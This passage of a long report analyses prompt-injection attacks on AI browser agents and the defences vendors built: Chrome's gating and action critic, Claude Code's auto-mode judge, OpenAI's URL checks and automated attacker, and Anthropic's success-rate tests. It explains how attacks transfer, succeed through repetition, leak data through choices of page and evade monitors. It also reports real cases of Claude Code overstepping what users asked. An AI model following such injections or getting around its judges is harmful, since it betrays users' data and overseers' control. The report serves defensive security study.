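| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.7% | 83.9% |

An attacker could therefore prepare a page on one model and use it on another. But the rates cover only pages that had already succeeded, and the benchmark doesn't include a commercial browser or a flagship model. A simple pop-up may succeed much less often against those.

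Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger WARD detector on their attack pages, which cut compromise on the fixed pages to zero for both types of agent. They then replaced the text of the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the malicious destinations. The retrained detector flagged 38.9% of these harmless pages for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, compared with 1.1% before retraining. It seems to have learned largely to flag pop-ups, whether or not they are malicious. Nobody had revised the attack pages against the retrained detector, so the zero compromise rate doesn't show how long the protection would last.

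### What repetition alone can do

An attacker can gain from repeated attempts even without learning anything between them. An injection that works 1% of the time has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of succeeding at least once in 64 independent tries. The chance is the same if the tries are spread across 64 people whose agents each visit a page containing the injection once.

Real attempts are rarely independent in this way. CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over all 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. But the tasks differed widely in difficulty, and repeating an attack that almost never works helps little. Revising the attack's text can help in such cases, because it changes the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

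In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded in a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so even a 0.5% success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

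### When a real attacker gets feedback

The competition's participants saw the agent's conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause and watched the agent respond. Dziemian and colleagues say real attackers usually see less, and call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. AdaptiveVPI's attacker gets more help in one respect, because it receives the defence's explanation. SnapGuard's feedback, for example, included the measured level of visual detail and the threshold the page had missed.

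A real attacker can get much of this by rehearsing on his own copy of a product, as Zenity Labs did with its invitation. A commercial product may show him only a refusal or a warning, without the reason. This slows the search, but Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers succeeded even with limited information and feedback. The researchers' attacking system also broke MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden test prompt, in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with information about how it worked.

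A vendor can look for accounts that try one variation of an attack after another, but it can't see tests that an attacker runs on his own hardware. WARD's code and models are public, so anyone can test attacks against it offline. An attacker can also practise on a different model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks found on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse, so the most robust model an attacker can get is a good one to practise on.

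The attacker can't watch a stranger's browser, so if the attack fails there, he doesn't learn whether a detector flagged the page, the agent ignored the pop-up or the user closed the tab. The stranger's task, settings and earlier conversation may also differ from those in his own tests. He sees only what reaches his server, such as a visit to the false sign-in page or text typed into it. With enough visitors, he could still show them different versions of a pop-up and count how many agents each one brings in.

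## Chrome's limits on sites and its separate check of actions

Google designed its agent for Chrome on the assumption that some page will eventually fool its model. Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, published the design on 8 December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* and called the model "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

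Chrome's design limits which websites the agent can use and has a second model check each action. It also includes confirmation prompts and a classifier that looks for prompt injections.

### One shopping task, step by step

Ana finds a recipe on a food blog and asks the agent to order the ingredients from her usual supermarket. In Parker's design, supplemented by Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the task runs as follows:

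1. Gemini shows Ana a plan, and she clicks "Start Task".
2. The main model, called the planner, proposes websites to use. A gating function, which sees no page content, decides which of them are relevant to Ana's request. It puts the blog in a read-only set and the supermarket, where the agent has to click and type, in a read-writable set.
3. The agent opens the blog. Chrome leaves out any frame whose origin is in neither set, such as an advertisement, so the frame's text never reaches the planner.
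4. While the planner works, a classifier checks the page for injections. If it finds one, Chrome blocks actions based on that content.
5. The planner proposes an action, such as adding flour to the basket. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about the action and decides whether it serves Ana's goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries something else. After repeated failures, it can hand control back to Ana.
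6. The supermarket has no saffron, so the planner proposes a spice shop. A variant of the critic has to find the shop relevant before Chrome adds it and opens its page. Code also checks that any address the model has written is a known, public one.
7. If a site requires a login, Chrome asks Ana for permission to use Google Password Manager. The model never receives the password.
8. At the checkout, the agent stops and Ana makes the payment herself.

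The filter in step 3 works on frames, so it doesn't remove readers' comments, which come from the blog's own origin. It can also miss advertising. Iqbal points out that when an outside company's script writes text straight into the page, the browser attributes that text to the site. On 1,270 real pages, the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way.

Chrome's first version of these limits was simpler than the design. Parker says it tracked only the read-writable set, but doesn't say whether the agent could read other sites freely. The agent may have been able to, because it read a frame from an unrelated domain when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August update for business customers, Berschadski (2026) says that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but doesn't mention the two sets.

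### Which layers are hard boundaries

Parker divides the defences into deterministic and probabilistic ones, which roughly matches the distinction between hard and soft boundaries. Several layers combine the two.

| Layer | What decides | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses written by the model must be known and public | Code | Hard |
| The model can't read passwords in Google Password Manager | Code | Hard |
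| Confirmation before opening banking, medical and similar sites | Code with a fixed list, then the user | Hard until the user answers |
| Limits on sites | A model selects the sites and code enforces the limits | Soft selection, hard enforcement |
| Confirmation before purchases, messages and similar steps | Partly a model, then the user | Mostly soft |
| Check of each action | A model | Soft |
| Page classifier | A model | Soft |

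It is unclear whether the confirmation before a purchase is a hard boundary. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, which suggests that it is. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", and compares this safeguard to Google's other classifiers, whose accuracy the company is still improving. Code may reliably enforce the pause once the system recognises a step as a purchase, but the system can fail to recognise one.

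Google's help page lists two levels of human involvement. The agent may ask the user to take over to complete a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends communications, modifies the user's data, submits web forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. 9to5Google (2026) reported that, at launch, users also had to press the button themselves to post on social media.

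Between April and August 2026, Google added starting a task to the list of actions the user must confirm. The user can now check the plan before the agent reads any new pages, but can't yet know what those pages will lead the agent to do. Once Ana has allowed Gemini to sign in to a site with Google Password Manager, that permission stays in her settings after the task ends, until she removes it.

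Gemini Spark, another Google agent, has a setting that can separate the agent more strongly from the user's signed-in accounts. Spark can work in the user's own Chrome, with all those accounts, or in a remote browser. In the remote browser, the task stops when a site asks for a login, and the user has to take over. An injection there would have access to fewer signed-in accounts, though Spark may still have personal data from connected apps.

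### The calendar attack on Chrome

Google hasn't published a test of Zenity's calendar attack on this design, so its likely effect has to be worked out from Parker's description.

The limits on sites might not stop the first jump, from the invitation's fake button to the attacker's website. The gate checks whether the website is relevant to accepting a meeting, and the attacker can choose a domain name that sounds like a scheduling service. The check for known, public addresses may not help either, because the attacker can publish the website well in advance. Parker doesn't explain what makes an address count as known.

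The gate is more likely to stop the agent from going to the password vault. An attacker can't rename 1Password's website, and accepting a meeting gives the agent no obvious reason to visit it. If the gate wrongly let the agent through, the remaining protection would be weaker. Parker's examples of sensitive sites are banks and medical services, not password managers. The prompt for Google Password Manager wouldn't appear, because in Zenity's attack 1Password's own extension signed the browser in.

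If the model proposes a path to a local folder, the address check should reject it because it isn't a public address. The check should also reject the last step of Zenity's attack, in which the agent added stolen data to the end of a web address, because nobody would have published that address before. This makes the check the most useful hard boundary against theft in the design.

The check could still miss data that an attacker encodes in the choice of which public pages the agent opens. If the burglar published ten pages, one for each digit, the agent could reveal Ana's door code by opening four of them in order. This would work only if the gate first accepted his website as relevant.

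None of these limits prevents an attacker from misusing a site that the task needs, such as Google Calendar in Miggo's attack. The critic might reject a new event if the user had only asked whether Saturday was free. If the user had asked for a booking, a new event would fit the request, and only the text in its description would be wrong.

The same problem arises between two sites that are both part of the task. Chrome's design lets data from any readable site go to any writable one, whereas SOPGuard prompts the user about each transfer between origins. Berschadski adds that a company's access rules also apply to an employee's agent, so the agent can't export data that the employee couldn't. These rules don't stop an injection from misusing access the employee does have.

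*ceLLMate* (2025) proposes a finer hard boundary, which researchers built for Chrome. It checks the browser's requests to a website against a policy for the task, using a map of the site, called an agent sitemap, to translate the requests into meaningful actions. For example, a policy for Ana's calendar could let the agent read events and answer invitations but not create events. The researchers report negligible overhead and say that current models choose suitable policies with high accuracy. As with Chrome's site limits, though, the hard enforcement depends on a soft choice of policy.

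### What the critic can't see

Parker says that nobody can poison the critic "directly from the web" because it receives no page content, though an attacker can still influence it through the action the planner proposes.

This protection also deprives the critic of context. If a genuine invitation asks guests to register on a conference website, the critic receives a request to accept a meeting and a proposal to open an unfamiliar site. A malicious invitation can produce exactly the same input, so the critic will either block some real registrations or let some attacks through.

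Clicks make this harder because a button labelled "Confirm" may accept a meeting or delete an account, depending on the page around it. The critic needs at least the label to judge the click, but the website supplies the label. Parker says that the critic sees no "unfiltered" untrusted content, so it may still receive some filtered text. Google hasn't published a list of the metadata.

### Outside tests and missing error rates

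Google offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches of these boundaries. According to The Hacker News (2025), these breaches include harmful actions without confirmation, theft of sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to approve or refuse, and bypasses of a mitigation that should have stopped an attack. A theft may therefore not qualify if a tired user approved it.

At least some of Zenity's attacks on Gemini in Chrome, which earned the company a bounty, got through the layers Google had built. It isn't clear which layer failed. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity's two detailed posts in August covered Atlas and Claude, not Gemini. In his talk abstract, Bargury says Gemini adds "untethered localhost access". Localhost isn't a public address, so if he is right, either the address check didn't cover it or the agent reached it by a route the check didn't examine.

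Attackers could exploit another flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel without prompt injection. Security Affairs' *Chrome security flaw enabled spying via Gemini Live assistant* explains that a malicious browser extension with only basic permissions could hijack the panel and use it to access local files. A check on the planner's actions offers no protection when an attacker takes over the panel itself. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google, which fixed it in early January 2026.

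Google has published no error rates for the critic, the gating function, the confirmations or the page classifier. Parker says that engineers measure attack success with automatically generated malicious sites and use the results to guide changes, but gives no figures. Eight months later, Berschadski writes that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" when an injection tries to hijack the agent. Google writes more cautiously on its help page that the safeguards "do not guarantee protection against all risks" and calls monitoring by the user the most important protection.

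### Measured errors of a shielded judge

Anthropic has published figures for a judge that works similarly in Claude Code, its programming agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. In auto mode, the judge, a second model, approves or blocks the riskier commands so that the user doesn't have to.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the full commands. Code removes tool results, such as files and web pages, because injections enter through them. It also removes the agent's comments so the agent can't argue for a bad action. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send secret settings to an outside address, the judge doesn't see the file, but it does see the command to send them, which the user didn't request.

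The judge works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same input and reasons before deciding. The second stage can only clear flagged actions, so it reduces false alarms but lets through some attacks that the first stage caught.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
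| Real cases of the agent overstepping that got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If a task had 20 checked actions and the errors were independent, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one of them in about 83% of tasks. With both stages, this falls to about 8%. The 17% is much less certain because it represents about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

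None of these cases involved an injection hijacking the agent in real use. In the 52 cases, the agent was trying to help and went too far. Anthropic found that in the cases the judge missed, it had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. Keeping out untrusted text doesn't prevent this error.

Anthropic's judge doesn't see the agent's comments or the tool results. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, Anthropic says, the judge can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic gave the judge this context, it did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. When the user's messages were removed too, the judge missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

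A blocked agent gets the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. Allowing retries makes false alarms tolerable, but it also gives a hijacked agent more than one chance. If each of three attempts to leak data independently had a 5.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 16%. The real figure is probably lower, since a judge that has blocked one version will often block similar ones. Chrome's critic also returns feedback, but Google doesn't say how many rejections it allows.

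Later tests suggest a way to recover some of the lost context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the original attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw. Code can look up such facts without passing the attacker's text to the judge.

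Anthropic also compared the judge with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one of their permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked it 89% of the time. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. However, they were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

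A third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is closer to browsing because some of its 72 injection scenarios involved web pages. Trajectory Labs tried each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with the judge switched off, so the test shows little about how much the judge contributed. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against the judge. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an automatic reviewer cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, but Anthropic doesn't say what that reviewer could see.

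These figures can't replace the missing figures for Chrome, because a typed command usually shows what it will do and where data will go, while the effect of a click depends on a page that Chrome's critic can't read.

### Tools that websites offer to agents

WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) could give a browser's critic clearer actions to judge. Google (2026) opened it to web developers for trials in Chrome 149. A website that uses it offers agents named tools, so an agent can call a function to book a table instead of working out which buttons to press. The call contains details such as the date and number of guests, which a critic can compare with the user's request.

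On 9 June 2026, Google (2026) warned developers of agents about two ways in which these tools can carry injections:

- **Malicious manifests:** A hostile website hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. The agent reads them when it looks at which tools are available.
- **Contaminated outputs:** An honest website's tool returns text from someone else, such as a user's comment, and that text contains an injection.

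Google recommends several hard limits, including user confirmation, a cap on the length of tool responses and a restriction to origins relevant to the task. It also suggests encoding untrusted text in Base64, which rewrites it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This prevents an attacker from imitating the marker that ends the untrusted section, but uses about 33% more tokens. The model still has to decode and read the text, so this remains a soft boundary.

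Google also recommends a critic that compares the user's request with the tool's name and arguments. This critic is only partly shielded from the website, because the website chooses the tool's name. Google (2026) recommends that websites use at most 30 characters for a name and 500 for a description. If the agent enforced the 30-character limit, the name would leave little room for persuasion. But a hostile website could still give an innocent name to a tool that does something else, and the critic could not tell.

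Websites can also label their tools. One label marks output that may contain other people's text, another marks actions with serious consequences, and a third marks tools that only read. The first would help in the calendar case, since Google Calendar could label an invitation's description as coming from an outsider. The read-only label is risky on a hostile site, because Google tells developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly states otherwise, and the site writes both.

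## How OpenAI and Anthropic train and restrict their browser agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to resist injections, then add limits and monitoring around the agent. OpenAI has described in some detail how it searches for attacks but has published hardly any success rates. Anthropic has published rates for its browser agent since August 2025, though it has changed the test several times.

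### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to write injections against Atlas's agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The attacking model writes an injection, for example in an email that the agent will read.
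2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had come across that injection.
3. The simulator returns the agent's actions and its full reasoning, and the attacking model revises the text.
4. After several rounds, the attacking model commits to a final version, and training reinforces what worked.

OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the reasoning, which it doesn't show to users. The attacking model also improves from one target to the next, and OpenAI says the model can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

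In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking model placed an email containing an injection in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

When the search finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent's model against it, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. The December 2025 update gave every Atlas user a model trained this way. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and it can feed techniques it sees real attackers using into the same process.

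OpenAI gives no success rate from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. There are reasons to doubt how much it helped. WARD's developers also trained their detector against an attacker that revised its text, and ordinary-looking pop-ups still got past it. The flaws Zenity reported in Atlas were still unpatched in August 2026, eight months after OpenAI described its method.

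OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the assistant to check every source about a new employee process, a broad request that made the attacker's job easier. But OpenAI says that filters on incoming text don't usually catch such well-developed attacks, because detecting the lie would require facts that the filter doesn't have.

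OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the worker's employer caps refunds in code.

### Checking an address before the agent opens it

OpenAI's most specific limit concerns data theft through a web address, the method Zenity Labs used on Comet. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's server. A strict list would also cause approval fatigue by producing many warnings.

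OpenAI instead checks the complete address against an index of public addresses. A crawler builds this index by exploring the web as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the system has the agent try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

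Suppose the burglar's home page is in the index. Ana's agent can open it, but if the agent adds a long password from her email to the end of the address, the new address won't match anything in the index. The check works even if the burglar's review has completely convinced the model, so it is a hard boundary until the user answers a warning.

As with Chrome's address check, an attacker could still encode a secret in the choice of public pages that the agent opens, for example with one page for each character. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would stop the agent from signalling a repeated letter by loading the same page again. According to the post, some data could still get out because an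 attacker can publish several pages for each letter. The post also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature.

The check does not guarantee protection against data leaks by other routes, such as a public comment, or against harmful actions like the WhatsApp messages and the Amazon order in Zenity's attacks on Atlas.

Harmless pages can also fail the check. A password-reset link or a private booking page isn't in a public index, so the user may see a warning. OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens.

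### Signed out, supervised or locked down

Some of Atlas's limits applied regardless of the address. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent couldn't download files, install extensions, run code in the browser or reach the user's file system. Perplexity had to add the file-system restriction to Comet after Zenity's report.

Users could also start the agent in logged-out mode, where it had none of the browser's existing cookies and couldn't use an account unless the user approved it. Like the signed-out profile in Ana's example, this keeps private data out of reach as long as the task needs no account.

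For tasks that need an account, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as banks if the user switched to another tab. Code can enforce this reliably, but it can only check that the agent's tab is active, not that the user is looking at it.

Lockdown Mode is much stricter. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing, whatever address the model produces. Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me".

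Lockdown Mode switches the browser agent off rather than making it safe to use. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, also lists Deep Research and file downloads among the disabled features. Stored pages can still contain injections, which may distort an answer. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

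Connected apps are the main remaining way for data to leave. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in company-managed workspaces. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who can see the result of each write action, and not to enable the action if an attacker might be able to see it. Miggo got private meeting details out of Gemini by having it create a calendar event that colleagues could read, an action this advice would give administrators reason to block.

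### OpenAI's browsers after Atlas

OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day and directed users to a browser in the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Chrome. These replacements differ in what an attacker could reach. The desktop app's browser doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, and OpenAI says it asks before using a new website unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. The extension can work in the user's signed-in sessions.

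A third option, the cloud browser, runs on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a version in July that worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required a login or payment. In August OpenAI relaxed this limit by adding sign-in for Plus and Pro subscribers.

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that a review model now checks each sign-in request for phishing, and the user then types the password into a form the agent's model can't see. The cloud browser is separate from the tabs and cookies on the user's computer. But once the user has signed in to a site, an injection can misuse that session. According to Notebookcheck, the user can end the session only by clearing the site's data in ChatGPT's settings, so the session may remain available for later tasks.

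### Anthropic's tests of Claude in Chrome

Anthropic started testing its browser extension, then called Claude for Chrome, with a small group of users in August 2025. It trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for recognising the injections and refusing to follow them. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies its human testers had missed, whereas Anthropic said in November 2025 that people consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks.

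The table gives Anthropic's published results for browser use. The rows marked "newer test" come from the announcement of the extension's general release in mid-2026.

| Test and model | Scenarios | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot version | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not given | Not given | 23.6% | 11.2% |
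| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Not given | 100 per environment | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 system card | 129 | Rate is per attempt | Yes | 31.5% | Not given |
| Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | 129 | Not given | Not given | Unclear | 0% reported |
| Newer test, Opus 4.5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Newer test, Opus 5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 3.8% | 0% |
| Newer test, Fable 5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.3% |

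The fall from 11.2% to 1.4% to zero in the figures with safeguards is misleading, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. In November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the model with its safeguards. On the newer test, 16.7% succeeded against the same model with the strongest safeguards from that November, about twelve times the earlier rate.

The newer test uses stronger attacks from professional testers, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Both tests count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes finishes a task without opening the page that contains the injection.

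The safeguards also helped much less on the newer test. In November they cut the rate for Opus 4.5 by more than four-fifths, from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the newer attacks, the older safeguards cut it by about a twentieth, from 17.6% to 16.7%, apparently because they had learned to recognise the attacks known when they were developed.

There is reason to be cautious about the latest attack success rates of zero, because Anthropic trains later models and safeguards on a library of attacks that have succeeded, and it doesn't say how much the attacks in the newer test differ from those in the library. Its attackers will presumably find new attacks. Anthropic has already retired the test it developed for the pilot, because no attack in it succeeded against its three latest models even with the safeguards off.

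### Older figures and the system cards

When the earliest result appeared, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". The figure applied to a mode in which the agent acted without asking, and Anthropic recommended at the time that users approve actions themselves.

The figures in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, come from a different series of tests. VentureBeat reports the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, measured across 129 browser environments against an attacker that changed its approach in response to the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The matching count suggests that Anthropic used the same environments, but the 31.5% is for a model without safeguards. The 3.8% on the newer test also shows that Opus 5 alone doesn't resist every attack.

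The true success rate could also be above zero even though no attack in the test succeeded. If each of 129 independent scenarios had been tried only once, a true rate of about 2% could still plausibly have produced no successes. More attempts per scenario would narrow the uncertainty, but only for attacks like those tested.

An attacker's success rate can rise sharply with repeated attempts. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a test separate from those of Claude in Chrome. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

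Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also includes a general benchmark from Gray Swan that covers other companies' models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. A shared benchmark is better for comparing companies than their separate tests, but this one measures models without the limits and monitoring of a finished browser.

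VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. This score can't be treated as a 3.7% attack success rate and compared with Anthropic's numbers, because OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of task, with no attacker who adapted.

### Fake clicks in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that an attacker could misuse Claude for Chrome without misleading the model. The extension has nine built-in tasks that users can start by clicking a button on claude.ai, such as finding promotional emails in Gmail and clicking their unsubscribe links. Manifold found that the extension never checks whether a person made the click. Another extension can forge the click in six lines of code (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

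The attack requires a malicious extension on the user's computer with permission to run scripts on claude.ai. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension can then start tasks that read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc, including its comments. OffSeq notes that the extension can't give Claude instructions of its own.

Anthropic introduced that restriction in May in response to an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, which had let other extensions send Claude any request. The change limited them to the fixed tasks, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that it did not restrict which extensions could make requests.

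Training the model can't fix this, because Claude receives what looks like a request from its user. Manifold reproduced the flaw with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. A check that compares Claude's actions with the user's request would probably fail too, because reading Gmail would match the forged request. Ordinary code in the extension could do better by refusing scripted clicks, since browsers mark whether a click came from a person's input or from a script.

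Manifold rated the flaw high severity in the default mode, where the user had to click an approval box before the task ran. It rated the flaw critical for users who had selected "Act without asking", because the agent then read the data silently. Anthropic says that Claude's side panel now approves actions automatically by default and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. It is unclear whether a forged task would trigger this pause.

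Manifold also reported a parameter that could bypass the permission prompts. According to TechRadar, Anthropic classed this finding as informational and argued that only its own internal systems set the parameter. OffSeq agrees that the parameter isn't exploitable by itself.

Malwarebytes writes that Anthropic acknowledged both reports within a day and later closed them as resolved. OffSeq says Anthropic was tracking the forged clicks as part of a broader issue. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic closed that report as a duplicate. The flaw remained, however. Manifold compared eight later releases and found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, which was current on 7 July.

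### What the monitors watch and what follows an alarm

Both companies run monitors while the agent works. OpenAI has several AI monitors that look for injections and block them, and it can update these monitors faster than it can retrain a model. The monitors also look for people who use OpenAI's products to develop attacks.

| What the monitor watches | Company | What happens after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
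| Page content and other material the agent reads | OpenAI | The monitor blocks the attack |
| Page content and other material the agent reads | Anthropic | Claude gets a warning and may ask the user |
| The next action | Anthropic | The system blocks the action |
| Data about to leave in an address | OpenAI | The user sees the data and decides, or the agent has to try another way |

Anthropic uses probes to check each page or email as Claude reads it. A probe is usually a small classifier that works from a model's internal activity. Claude itself decides what to do with a probe's warning, so this is a soft boundary in both judgement and enforcement. In the BrowseSafe++ test, models often followed injections that they had flagged when asked to classify the page, which suggests that a warning may not be enough.

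Anthropic's second defence is an action classifier. Before Claude opens a new site or types text into a page, the classifier compares the step with the user's original request, and code blocks the step if it doesn't match. Anthropic says it uses the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode, whose judge receives the agent's earlier commands as well as the proposed one. If the browser version works the same way, it could detect a suspicious sequence, such as opening an inbox and then an unfamiliar form. Unlike OpenAI's address check, the classifier also checks text before the agent submits it.

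OpenAI applied Safe Url, its check on outgoing data, to navigation and bookmarks in Atlas. When Safe Url finds that opening an address would send information from the conversation to another party, the system may show the user that information, so the user can refuse to share something such as a door code or a password.

Anthropic's figures give only a rough estimate of how much monitoring helps. On the newer test, Opus 5 followed 3.8% of the attacks that reached it when it had no safeguards, and none when the probes and the classifier were running. Anthropic tested the two together, so the result doesn't show which one stopped the attacks. Anthropic also checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable test of its monitors, and neither company gives a false-positive rate for its browser agent.

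Outside attackers have had more success than Anthropic's test suggests. In August 2026, Zenity showed Claude's extension leaking Gmail messages and helping to take over accounts. Those attacks don't directly contradict the zeros in Anthropic's test, since Zenity may have tested an older model or a version without the new classifier.

### Whether the companies expect a complete fix

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It said the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Its stated aim is an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. This is a lower standard than being impossible to deceive. In March 2026 it added that a "maximally intelligent" model should resist social engineering better than a person, but that relying on this wouldn't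 always be feasible or affordable.

Anthropic aims to build agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from prompt injection. In November 2025 it called the problem "far from" solved, and said that no browser agent was immune and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does. Anthropic still called prompt injection "a moving target" when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying users, with its best results so far.

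## Planning before reading untrusted text

In the browser agents described so far, the model that chooses the next action also reads web pages. Chrome's site limits and SOPGuard restrict what that model can do once an injection has reached it. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes the whole plan before the system reads any untrusted text.

### How CaMeL runs a task

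CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and acts while another processes untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the parts. Together they run a task like this:

1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
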